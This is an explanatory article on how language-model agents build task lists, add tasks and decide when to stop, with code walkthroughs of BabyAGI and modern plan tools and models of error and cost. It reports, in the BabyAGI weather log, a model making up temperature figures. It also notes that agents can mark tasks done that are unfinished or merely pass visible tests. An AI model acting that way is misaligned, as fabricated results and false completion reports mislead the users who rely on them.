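# How language-model agents split goals into tasks, add new tasks and decide when to stop

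## Agents, loops and task lists

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, such as moving a small web application from one database to another. On a job of that size, the agent often writes its own list of tasks, works through it, adds tasks that nobody foresaw and eventually stops. The user may be away the whole time. Whether the application works afterwards depends partly on how well the model writes code and partly on which tasks the agent included, which it left out and when it treated the job as done.

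### The model and the software around it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software converts into integers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far, and converts it into tokens. The model then produces new tokens, which the software converts back into text. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one request, counting both input and output.

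A language model can only output text. To let it act, programmers describe tools in the prompt, such as one that runs a shell command and one that edits a file. The model can then output a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The surrounding software reads the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt therefore grows with each call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

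That surrounding software is the harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, uses the word for everything that turns a bare model into a working agent: file access, permissions, the loading of saved notes, and the loop itself. Models are stateless, meaning that they keep nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend everything the model should take into account with each request.

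The loop is surprisingly short. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small agent called Ark in order to lay out the parts, and its main loop takes up 18 lines of Python. In outline:

```
start with an empty memory
repeat, up to a maximum number of times:
    ask the model for its next tool call, given the task and the memory
    if the call is "finish": check the result and return it
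    otherwise: run the tool and add its output to the memory
if the maximum is reached: stop with an error
```

This loop can end in two ways. One is the `finish` call, which is Ark's completion signal, meaning model output that the harness treats as marking the work done. The other is the maximum, a hard bound that ends the run whatever the model outputs. Codex has no `finish` tool, so its completion signal is a reply to the user that contains no tool call.

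### ReAct

Ark's loop is based on a pattern from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which an agent reasons, acts, observes and repeats. The title combines "reason" and "act". At step $t$, the agent has a context $c_t$, which consists of every observation and action so far, and it picks its next action, such as opening a drawer or searching for a page, from a set $A$. *ReAct* enlarges that set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language. An action from $L$ is called a "thought". It doesn't change the outside world or produce an observation, but it is added to the context, so $c_{t+1}$ is $c_t$ plus the thought, and the agent can use it in later choices.

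Yao and colleagues include breaking a goal into parts and tracking progress among the useful kinds of thought. A ReAct agent can therefore have a plan of sorts without a separate task list, since the plan is a few sentences in the transcript.

ReAct's results were mixed. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a model with one or two worked examples in its prompt beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, ReAct got 27.4% right, slightly below the 29.4% that the same model got by reasoning without tools. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failed ReAct runs on HotpotQA and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

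There is also some doubt about why ReAct worked where it did. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) finds that performance in ALFWorld depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the test problem, not on interleaving thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts said. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms was enough to disrupt the results. This is a good reason not to cite ReAct as proof that writing out a plan makes a model plan better. The finding doesn't count against ReAct's loop, which is the part that lasted. Valente compared Ark with Codex and with OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, and found that all three run a plain `while` loop in which the model picks the next tool.

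### Why an agent would keep a list

Partway through the database job, the context holds the application's settings, its table definitions, a few dozen files of queries and the output of several test runs. When the context is nearly full, harnesses compact the conversation by replacing it with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may not be kept, so the agent could lose an opening instruction such as "leave the billing tables alone".

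Ark handles the problem more crudely. It resends only the four most recent steps, along with an automatic summary of which files the agent has read, what it has searched for and whether it has run the tests. Valente does not list the model's thoughts among the items sent back to it, so a plan written in a thought at step one is apparently gone by step two. That may be tolerable when a task takes about seven tool calls, which was Ark's average, but it would be unworkable for a migration. A task list avoids this problem because the harness can store it outside the conversation and resend it whenever the model needs it.

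Long jobs also outlast a single run. Each new Claude Code session begins with an empty context window, unless the user resumes an old session, but a task list saved to disk remains available. Learn Claude Code's *Task System*, an independent tutorial, gives this as the main reason to store the list in a file instead of keeping it in the conversation.

An agent can also hand a task to a subagent, which is a separate model run with its own context. A subagent could, for example, read all the query files and return a one-page summary, without the files taking up room in the main agent's context window. If subagents can start their own subagents, the whole system is a recursive agent. In either case, something has to record which run has which task. In Claude Code's experimental agent teams feature, several sessions work from one shared list.

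### Forms of list

In the simplest design, the agent keeps no task list. The model reads the transcript and picks the next step, as in ReAct. This probably works well enough for a five-step job.

A flat list is a series of tasks, each with a status. An earlier edition of Anthropic's developer documentation describes a list that the agent creates for jobs of three or more distinct actions, with items that go from pending to in progress to completed. For the migration, the tasks might be to create the new tables, copy the data, convert the queries, run the tests and switch over. The list puts these tasks in order but doesn't show whether they have to be done in that order.

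A dependency graph makes the order explicit by listing, for each task, the tasks that block it. Copying the data has to wait for the new tables, but converting the queries doesn't depend on the copying, so two subagents could do those tasks at the same time. When both finish, the harness can mark the test run as ready to start.

In a tree, tasks contain smaller tasks. "Convert the queries" has one branch for user accounts, one for orders and one for search, and the parent counts as done when all its branches are. Trees suit recursive agents because each subagent can take a branch and split it further. But a plain tree can't record dependencies between branches. If the orders code relies on a function that belongs to the accounts branch, the agent working on orders may not discover this until its code fails.

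### Four decisions in one migration

Whatever form the list takes, the agent has to decide how to split the job, how much effort to put into each part, which tasks to add as it works and when to stop.

Decomposition means splitting a goal or task into smaller ones, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to do it. The agent could split the migration by stage, as in the flat list above, but then nothing works end to end until the last stage. Or it could split by feature, moving user accounts over completely, then orders, then search. Each feature can be tested as soon as it is moved, but the application has to run on two databases for a while, and keeping them in sync takes extra code.

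An agent should match its effort to what each task requires. Changing the connection settings takes one edit, while converting queries that do arithmetic on dates may require reading the documentation of both databases and testing the result on a copy of the data. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes five levels of effort, from low to max, which a developer can choose for a whole session or a single subagent, and an optional budget that limits the dollars or rounds of tool use a run may consume. Within those limits, the agent still has to divide its effort among tasks, and if nothing prevents it, it can spend an hour on a simple edit to the settings file.

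Some of the tasks an agent adds are necessary to reach the goal, while others are optional improvements. For example, the agent may discover a nightly report script that connects directly to the old database. Unless updating the script goes on the list, the migration will break the reports. The agent may also find duplicated code and an outdated library, which would be nice to fix but weren't part of the request. Each new task can lead to more. The new-task rate, *m*, is the average number of new tasks created for each task finished. Finishing a task removes one item from the list and adds *m* on average, so the list grows when *m* is above one.

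An agent that stops when every item on its list is ticked may stop before the work is done. For example, the tests may have passed against an empty database, with nobody comparing the row counts. One of Ark's two failures in a ten-task trial was similar. Asked to rename a function, the agent changed the definition and the test it could see, but missed another module that still used the old name. The visible tests passed and the agent finished, but a hidden check afterwards failed. Valente ran each task only once, so this failure can't show how often the problem occurs, but it does show that a run can look complete based on what the agent can see.

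Experimenters deal with this by keeping a check of their own, and three benchmarks recur in the research:

- SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, screened by human reviewers, in which the agent must produce a code change that passes tests it hasn't seen.
- Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a job such as building a program or configuring a server, and automatic tests then inspect the result.
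- ALFWorld, the game from the ReAct experiments, asks for chores such as finding, heating and putting away an object through typed commands, and the game itself registers success.

### From AutoGPT to the coding agents of 2026

Agents with explicit task lists became widely known within a few days in the spring of 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm in Seattle, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether the whole process could run by itself. According to the notes in his repository, *BabyAGI*, his first version dates from 28 March, and the pared-down version he published had 140 lines, 105 of them code. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT (later AutoGPT) on 30 March, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Users gave AutoGPT a goal, and it worked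 out the sub-tasks. Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, write that BabyAGI carried out a task, created follow-up tasks from the result, reordered the queue and repeated the cycle until the queue was empty or some other condition ended the run. Nakajima's original only produced text, but other developers soon built versions that could act on the internet.

AutoGPT soon became known for getting stuck repeating a sub-task it had already done. Each pass cost money, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk. Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, a catalogue page that reproduces the project's later README, credits the original with introducing task planning as a method for building autonomous agents. That seems a little generous, since ReAct agents were already splitting goals in their thoughts five months earlier. But BabyAGI did keep its task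 list in the program's memory, separate from the model's running text.

Three years later, models mostly managed the task list themselves. By January 2026 Codex included a plan tool, `update_plan`, which the model calls to write or update its task list. Claude Code had `TodoWrite`, which kept a flat list. According to Anthropic's *Todo リスト*, a Japanese edition of its documentation, separate tools for creating, reading and updating tasks replaced `TodoWrite` starting with version 2.1.142. In *All insights*, ayushjj summarises a Claude Code team member's explanation that the flat list was essential for earlier models but constrained better ones, so the team built a replacement that could handle dependencies and coordinate several agents.

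According to Anthropic's current documentation, newer models track multi-step work without a written list. Anthropic now supplies the task tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and their predecessors, and developers have to switch them on for any other model. This is a vendor's judgement of its own models, and it doesn't obviously apply to a list that has to survive a restart or that several agents share, which still needs to be stored outside the model.

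## What the code and prompts show

An agent's source code determines what its harness does with a task list, and its prompts show what the developers wanted the model to do with that list. Both are public for many agents, and reading them can settle questions where second-hand descriptions disagree, such as how BabyAGI stops.

### The BabyAGI loop

LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* contains a complete and readable copy of the loop. LangChain is an open-source library for building software around language models, and the guide adapts Nakajima's program to it. The program keeps its tasks in a queue and always takes the first one. Unless the user supplies a different opening task, the queue starts with a single item, "Make a todo list". In outline:

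```
put the opening task in the queue
repeat:
    if the queue contains any tasks:
        take the first task and execute it         (model call 1)
        store the result
        ask for new tasks and add them             (model call 2)
        ask for the whole queue in a new order     (model call 3)
    add one to the iteration count
    if the user set a cap and the count has reached it: stop
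```

Each of the three model calls has its own prompt.

| Call | What the prompt contains | What the model should return |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The objective, the current task and up to five earlier tasks | A result, as free text |
| Task creation | The objective, the task just finished, its result and the unfinished tasks | New tasks that don't overlap with the unfinished ones |
| Reprioritisation | The objective, the unfinished tasks and the next task number | The same tasks in a better order, as a numbered list |

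The program stores every result in a vector store, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning, and searches it before each execution call. But the search function returns only the names of earlier tasks, not their results. The execution prompt may therefore list an earlier task of gathering temperature data, for example, without including the temperatures.

The task-creation prompt includes all the unfinished tasks but only the latest finished one, so nothing in it prevents the model from proposing a task it completed three passes earlier. The reprioritisation prompt includes an instruction not to remove any tasks. So none of the three calls lets the model drop a task that has become pointless or judge whether it has met the objective. Tasks are meant to leave the queue only when they are executed, but the program overwrites the queue with whatever the reprioritisation call returns,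 so any task the model accidentally omits is lost.

### Three passes on a weather report

The guide includes the log of a run capped at three iterations. The objective was to write that day's weather report for San Francisco.

On the first pass, the model executed "Make a todo list" and returned four steps, from checking the temperature range to publishing the report. The program stored these steps as the result, not as tasks, and passed them to the task-creation call, which wrote its own list. The queue then had five tasks: gather the expected temperature range, collect data on rain, analyse the data and create the report, check the current conditions, and publish. In this order, the agent would have written the report before checking the current conditions.

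On the second pass, the model executed the first of these tasks and reported a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It had no tool for looking up the weather, so it must have made the figures up. According to LangChain's guide, BabyAGI can only "pretend to execute tasks". The task-creation call then added five more tasks, bringing the queue to nine. They included checking for weather warnings, researching historical patterns and comparing the expected temperatures with the historical average. Another was to determine the probability of rain, which overlaps with the existing task of collecting data on rain, despite the instruction to avoid overlaps.

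On the third pass, the model checked the current conditions and gave the day's range as 60 to 70 degrees, which contradicts the second pass. Such a contradiction would be expected, because the execution prompt includes the names of earlier tasks but not their results. The run then reached its cap, so the agent never wrote the report. That task was seventh of the eight remaining, not counting any that the last task-creation call may have added.

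On each of the first two passes, the program removed one task and added five, so the new-task rate *m* was five. One short run can't establish a typical rate, but it shows how easily the queue can grow beyond what the goal requires when the program requests new tasks after every result.

### When the queue is empty

LangChain's Python code for BabyAGI doesn't stop when the task queue is empty, although Belcic and Stryker say that BabyAGI does. The loop begins with `while True`, and the only way out is to reach the iteration cap. When the queue is empty, the program skips the work, adds one to the count and repeats the loop. If the user set a cap, these idle passes use up the remaining iterations almost instantly. If not, the program never exits. According to a comment beside the setting, without a cap it "will keep on going forever". The idle passes make no model calls, so they add no fees.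 A later packaged version from LangChain has the same loop and no other exit.

In practice the queue may never become empty, because the program treats every non-blank line of the model's reply to the task-creation call as a task. The prompt asks for an array, so a model with nothing to add might return an empty one, `[]`, and the program would add a task named "[]" to the queue. A reply such as "No further tasks are needed" would also become a task.

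Even then, the reprioritisation call runs, with a prompt that contains no tasks but requests a numbered list. If the model replies that there are no tasks to prioritise and ends the sentence with a full stop, the program treats everything before the full stop as a task number. On the next pass, it tries to convert those words to an integer and crashes. The weather run was too short for any of this to happen, but it follows from the code.

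Nakajima's own script later handled the situation better. *BabyAGI源码解读(2)*, a Chinese walkthrough of the source code, reproduces a version that prints "Done." and leaves the loop when the queue is empty. Its task-creation prompt gives the model a fixed sentence to use when it has no tasks to add, and the program discards that sentence because it has no number before the full stop. Belcic and Stryker's description fits both this version and LangChain's JavaScript port, whose documentation, *BabyAGI*, states that a run ends when the task list is empty or the maximum number of iterations is reached. But Nakajima's README describes the script as "running an infinite loop", which is closer to the Python port.

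Whether BabyAGI stops on an empty queue depends on the version. In all the versions whose code is quoted here, an empty queue is only indirect evidence of success, because the program has run out of proposed tasks but no call has compared the results with the objective.

### One call per turn

On each turn of its loop, AutoGPT makes a single model call that returns the model's thoughts, a plan and the next command. Unlike BabyAGI, it has no separate calls for creating and ordering tasks. The model writes a new plan as text on every turn, which makes AutoGPT more similar to ReAct than to BabyAGI.

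This design is still in use. *Terminal-World* (2026) reproduces the system prompt of Terminus 2, an agent that works through a Linux command line. Each reply has to be a JSON object, a standard format for named fields, with up to four parts:

- `analysis` covers what the latest terminal output shows, what the agent has accomplished and what remains.
- `plan` describes the next commands, the reasons for them and the expected effect of each.
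- `commands` lists the exact keystrokes to send and how many seconds to wait after each.
- `task_complete` is optional and counts as false unless the model sets it to true.

In the database migration, the agent might write in its analysis that the new tables exist but are empty. Its plan would then be to run the copying script and compare row counts, and its commands would carry out those two steps.

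With a single call, the model has the latest output in its prompt when it plans, which is an advantage over BabyAGI. BabyAGI's reprioritisation call receives only the names of tasks, so it can't move a task up the list in response to a new error message unless the task-creation call has already turned the error into a task. The disadvantage of the single call is that the plan has no separate items and no record of their status. If one reply includes "update the report script" and the next leaves it out, the software can't determine whether the agent did the task, abandoned it or left it out by mistake.

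### Plan tools

A plan tool adds a stored list but keeps the single stream of model calls. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with parts they could switch on and off, and published its prompts in full. The harness's plan tool is called `update_plan`, like the one in Codex.

The system prompt requires the model to call `update_plan` first on any job of about three or more steps. If there is no plan on the first turn, the harness inserts a reminder to make one. Each item in the plan has a description, a status (pending, in progress or completed) and a second description phrased like "Fixing the parser". Claude Code's task tools have the same extra field, which a progress display can show while the task is active.

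From then on, the model follows four rules. It sends the complete list with every update, keeps exactly one item in progress, marks an item completed as soon as the work is done, and adds new tasks as it discovers them. Suppose that the agent is converting queries when it comes across the nightly report script. Its next call to `update_plan` would contain something like this:

```
completed     Create the new tables
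completed     Copy the data
in progress   Convert the queries
pending       Update the nightly report script
pending       Run the tests
pending       Switch over
```

Only the fourth line is new, but the model has to write out all six because the tool replaces the old list with the new one. This keeps the tool simple. The model doesn't need to track task numbers or choose between adding, editing and deleting. But longer lists take more tokens to update, and a task left out by mistake looks the same as one removed on purpose.

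Before every later turn, the harness adds the current plan to the end of the model's input without saving it in the conversation history. The input therefore contains only the latest copy, whereas storing the plan in the history would leave an old copy from each turn. Keeping the plan out of the history also prevents compaction from summarising it away. However, the plan is held only in the program's memory, so it would be lost in a restart unless something else saved it.

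Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a slightly different set of tools in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. `write_todos` creates or replaces the whole list, much like `update_plan`. Three more tools work with the list once it exists:

- `update_todo` changes one task, which the model can identify by number or title.
- `complete_todo` marks a task as done, with an optional note on what the agent accomplished.
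- `list_todos` returns the tasks with the active one first, then those still to do, then the finished ones.

With these tools, the model can mark an item as done without rewriting the other five. But none of them can add just one task to the list, so when the agent discovers the report script, it still has to send the full list through `write_todos`.

The bigger difference is how the two systems implement the rule about one active item. Fan and colleagues' harness states the rule in its prompts. The description of its `update_plan` tool lists no errors for bad calls, although the descriptions of most of its other tools do. OpenDev enforces the rule in software: when the model sets a task to "doing", `update_todo` returns the previously active task to "todo". If the agent is halfway through the queries and sets the report script to "doing", the list shows the queries as unfinished even if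 the model doesn't update them itself.

OpenDev has a planning mode in which the agent can read files but not change the project. The user then approves the plan or sends it back with comments. Once the user approves it, the software copies the steps into the first to-do list. A user who knows about the nightly reports can add them before the agent touches the database. With `update_plan`, the model writes the first list itself and can start work immediately.

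### Lists with dependencies

Neither `update_plan` nor OpenDev's tools record which tasks depend on which. A dependency graph needs two more fields for each task, one for a fixed identifier and one for the identifiers of the tasks it has to wait for.

| ID | Task | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create the new tables | none |
| 2 | Copy the data | 1 |
| 3 | Convert the queries | 1 |
| 4 | Update the nightly report script | 1 |
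| 5 | Run the tests | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Switch over | 5 |

The software can now work out for itself what the agent could do next. If $D(t)$ is the set of tasks that task $t$ waits for, then

$$t \text{ is ready} \iff t \text{ is pending and every } d \in D(t) \text{ is completed.}$$

Once task 1 is complete, tasks 2, 3 and 4 are all ready, so a rule that allows only one active item would make it harder to work on them in parallel. OpenDev can run several subagents at once, but its to-do list can mark only one task as "doing" at a time.

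The extra structure makes new mistakes possible. When the agent discovers the report script, it has to add task 4 and also change task 5 so that the tests wait for the script. If it doesn't change task 5, the software will treat the tests as ready too early, and the migration could go ahead with the reports still broken. With a flat list, the agent would only have to put the new task above "Run the tests". A graph can also lock up. If task 2 waits for task 3 and task 3 waits for task 2, neither will ever be ready, so the software should check for circular dependencies whenever the model adds a dependency.

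### Why Claude Code changed its tools

Claude Code moved from a flat task list to one with dependencies. *Seeing like an agent*, an April 2026 Anthropic post by Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, explains why and confirms the outline of ayushjj's summary.

When Claude Code launched, the team gave the model a to-do list tool, `TodoWrite`, to keep it on track. The model still often forgot what it had to do, so the team had the harness insert a reminder every five turns. The team later replaced the tool for two reasons. As the models improved, the reminders led Claude to stick to the list even when it should have changed course. Claude Opus 4.5 was also much better than earlier models at using subagents, and the team couldn't see how several subagents would coordinate through the existing list. In the replacement, subagents can share updates, and the model can alter or delete tasks.

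Anthropic's documentation reflects the change. In an earlier edition, items were removed only once every task in a group was complete. In the current edition, the model deletes any single task it no longer needs. The harness also assigns each new task an identifier, so the model can revise one task without rewriting the rest. A list shared by several agents more or less requires this, because if two agents each resent the complete list, the later one could erase what the other had just added.

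Shihipar works on the product, so his post is good evidence of the team's reasons. It's weaker evidence that the old list limited the models, because it includes no figures for how often Claude stuck to an outdated list and no comparison of the same model with and without the reminders. Fan and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice in the same year, with a harness that shows the plan on every turn. Their reminder includes an instruction to keep the plan up to date, which might reduce the rigidity that Anthropic noticed, but the wording alone isn't enough to show whether it does. Their experiments on whether the plan tool helps had different results for weaker and stronger models.

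Some newer Anthropic models no longer get the task tools by default. Anthropic's documentation recommends turning the tools on for these models only if an application reads the tool calls to log activity or show progress. This suggests that the written list is mainly for the people and programs watching the agent.

### Instructions and behaviour

Code is stronger evidence of how an agent behaves than prompts are. OpenDev's limit of one active task should hold whenever the model calls `update_todo`, because the software enforces it. The same rule in Fan and colleagues' harness holds only when the model complies. They repeat it in the planning prompt, the tool description and the reminder before each turn, and again in the command-line-only version of the harness. This repetition suggests that models don't reliably follow the rule after reading it once, although the developers may just have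 been cautious.

Some harness code is more direct evidence of what models get wrong. Claude Code corrects certain misnamed fields in the model's task calls, such as `task_id` where the tool expects `taskId`. Fan and colleagues' harness detects when a model repeats an identical tool call and sends it a reminder at the fifth repetition. Developers have little reason to write such code unless they have seen the mistake, or at least expect it. But the code can't be used to tell how often models make the mistake.

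The hardest instruction to check from the prompts is to mark a task completed only when it is done. `update_plan` only changes the stored list. It doesn't run tests or open files, so an agent that copied half of the customer records and marked "Copy the data" completed would leave the same plan as one that copied them all.

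## Mathematical models of splitting and growth

An agent that marks "Copy the data" completed after copying half the customer records passes the error on to every later task. Simple models can help estimate how much damage such errors do over a long job, how many tokens splitting the job saves, and whether a task list will run out. Numbers without a named source are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

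### How errors compound

Suppose a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the job. Then

$$P(\text{job succeeds}) = p^n.$$

If a job needs every step to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.99, a job of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, a job of 100 steps about 37%, and a job of 1,000 steps about 0.004%. Raising *p* to 0.999 brings the 1,000-step job up to about 37%, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate per step can complete a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

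Splitting a job doesn't by itself make it more likely to succeed. If ten subagents take ten steps each, each has a 90% chance of success, and the chance that all ten succeed is still 37%. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) give the condition under which splitting helps: the product of the parts' success probabilities must exceed the probability of completing the job unsplit. They expect splitting to meet this condition because a model that sees only the relevant context should choose better actions, but they assume this improvement and don't derive it. If a narrower context raised *p*, the success probability of each step, from 0.99 to 0.995, the 100-step job would succeed 61% of the time.

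Checking makes a much bigger difference, especially when the agent checks often. Suppose the agent has a perfect test for the 1,000-step job at *p* = 0.99. If it tests only at the end and starts again after each failure, it needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If it tests after every step and repeats only the steps that failed, it needs about 1,010 steps. Even an imperfect test that catches nine errors in ten, and never rejects correct work, raises the effective *p* from 0.99 to about 0.999.

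The formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they notice their mistakes. An agent that sees a failing test can often fix the code, so the error makes the run longer instead of ruining it. This means *n* is not fixed. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Steps also differ in how much they matter. In that paper's main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything externally: renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. So $p^n$ is a better guide to jobs in which errors go unnoticed than to jobs with good tests.

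### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) checked every move as language models solved the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Without checking, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have essentially no chance of completing it.

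The MAKER system uses a separate agent for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next agent's prompt, so no agent has to read the full history of moves.

MAKER then puts every move to a vote. It samples answers to the same prompt until one answer is ahead of every other by *v* votes. In the worst case, all the wrong samples agree with each other, and the correct answer wins with probability

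$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{v}}.$$

Here is what the formula gives for a model that gets 99% of moves right:

| Required lead | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of a flawless million-move run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate about a hundredfold, so for a job of *s* steps the lead needs to grow only in proportion to $\ln s$, and the total cost grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. In their run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model whose short responses had an error rate on the order of one in a thousand. With a lead of three, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

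The savings depend on keeping each agent's part tiny. If an agent had to produce *b* moves at once, two samples would count as the same vote only if all *b* moves matched, and a sample would be entirely correct with probability $p^b$. The cost therefore grows exponentially with *b*, for the same reason as in the earlier example of testing only at the end. At *p* = 0.99, giving each agent 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as giving it one, and 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much.

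Voting also requires errors to be fairly independent, since more votes don't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found that responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and that badly formatted responses often had confused reasoning. MAKER discards both kinds of response and samples again. When the researchers allowed long responses and repaired the formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would produce. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds to settle.

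The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A short description of the disks gives an agent everything it needs, and the supplied strategy leaves one correct move at each step, so votes can match exactly. The researchers also knew the number of steps and the right answer to each, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the required lead in votes before the full run.

A database migration has few of these features. Two correct conversions of the same query may use different wording, so an exact-match vote would count them as disagreeing. The number of steps is also unknown at the start, because the agent hasn't yet found the nightly report script. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight, and leave jobs with an unknown number of steps to future work. They also tried agents that split large multiplications by themselves, and they call the results promising.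 The million-step run is strong evidence for checking small steps, but it provides almost no evidence that an agent can work out what the steps should be.

### The cost of re-reading

Splitting can also save tokens, because the harness resends the conversation on every turn. If each turn adds *c* tokens, the model reads *c* tokens on the first turn, 2*c* on the second and *nc* on the last. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the total:

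$$c + 2c + \dots + nc = \frac{cn(n+1)}{2} \approx \frac{cn^2}{2}.$$

A run with twice as many turns therefore reads about four times as many tokens. Now suppose that the agent divides the turns equally among *k* subagents, each of which starts with an empty history. Each subagent reads about $c(n/k)^2/2$ tokens. It also has an overhead of *o* tokens for its instructions, the files it has to read again and its report to the main agent. Together the subagents cost

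$$T(k) = \frac{cn^2}{2k} + ko.$$

More subagents mean less re-reading but more overhead. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives the cheapest number, $k = n\sqrt{c/2o}$. For a run of 100 turns with *c* = 1,000 and *o* = 20,000, this is about 16:

| Subagents | Re-reading (tokens) | Overhead (tokens) | Total (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one agent) | 5,000,000 | 0 | 5,000,000 |
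| 4 | 1,250,000 | 80,000 | 1,330,000 |
| 8 | 625,000 | 160,000 | 785,000 |
| 16 | 312,500 | 320,000 | 632,500 |
| 32 | 156,250 | 640,000 | 796,250 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few splits. The exact number of subagents isn't critical, because using half or twice the best number is only about 25% worse.

The values of *n* and *c* are realistic. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analysed 600 published runs of coding agents and found median lengths of 60 to 134 turns, depending on the model and harness. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) found that tool results in Claude Code and Codex sessions averaged 4,194 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens. The overhead *o* is harder to estimate. In the same data, the brief to a subagent and its report back totalled only about 2,000 tokens. With that value, the formula gives 50 subagents with two turns each, which is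 absurd. A sensible value has to include everything the subagent must read before it can start.

The biggest omission is cached input. When a prompt starts with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and usually charges much less for that part. Bolin writes that the Codex loop is quadratic in the data it sends, but that cache hits make the computation needed to run the model linear. In Kumar and Pandey's simulation, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, so counting every token at full price would overstate the cost about sevenfold. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the single agent in the example costs the equivalent of about 0.6 million full-price tokens. Caching alone therefore saves about as much as using 16 subagents did without it. With caching, the best split is five subagents, which cost about 0.3 million, half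 as much as the single agent.

Subagents may benefit less from the cache. *Spine* (2026) points out that when agents receive the same content after different opening text, ordinary caching can't reuse the computation, so each agent has to process the content again.

Harnesses also compact single agents' histories, which keeps them shorter than the model assumes. Across 6,567 sessions, Rong He found that total input grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 1.39, not 2. Doubling the number of rounds therefore multiplied total input by about 2.6 instead of 4.

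Splitting may also change the number of turns. In experiments from *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a recursive agent used far fewer tokens than a single agent on TextCraft-Synth, where both had learned long strategies. On two other tasks the recursive agent used many more, because the single agent had learned only short, simple strategies and so did little re-reading that splitting could avoid.

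The formula also assumes that the parts are independent. If the subagent converting the orders code needs a function from the accounts branch, it has to wait for the function, read the other branch or guess. Waiting takes time, reading adds tokens, and guessing adds errors of the kind that $p^n$ describes.

Finally, merging the results can lose information. Rong He models a tree of agents in which the bottom layer makes *N* findings and each layer above summarises what it receives. With *d* layers of summaries, the number of findings that reach the final answer is

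$$C^d N^{1-\delta},$$

where *C* is the chance that a single item survives a summary and $\delta$ measures how much worse retention gets when more items compete. Narrower contexts don't reduce the crowding loss, because the smaller losses at each layer multiply to the same total. Each extra layer just adds another factor of *C*. Rong He estimated *C* at 0.57 and $\delta$ at 0.34, and also estimated that about one brief in sixteen goes off target. With 100 findings, about 12 would survive with one layer and about 6 with two.

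These constants probably exaggerate the loss. They come from what research agents carried forward from web searches, not from subagents' reports, and they count results the agent didn't need as lost. The model also includes an offsetting benefit, since an error in a subagent's context may disappear when the subagent finishes. If 2% of items are wrong, a main agent that reads 100 items has a 13% chance of seeing no errors, while one that reads ten summaries with the same error rate has an 82% chance. Rong He calculates that, at equal spending, two layers deliver more findings than one when the number of findings exceeds about 400.

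### When a task list runs out

So far the amount of work has been fixed, but agents also add tasks. At a new-task rate of *m*, one task leads on average to *m* more, which lead to another $m^2$, and so on. If *m* is below one, the expected total, including the original task, is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}.$$

That gives 5 tasks at *m* = 0.8, 20 at *m* = 0.95 and 100 at *m* = 0.99. When *m* is close to 1, a small change in it greatly changes the number of tasks.

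A task list can be modeled as a branching process, in which each task independently creates a random number of new tasks, *m* on average. When *m* is below one, the list is certain to run out eventually. When *m* is exactly one, the list is still certain to run out (unless every task creates exactly one more), but the expected total number of tasks is infinite because a few extremely long runs dominate the average. When *m* is above one, the list has some chance of never running out.

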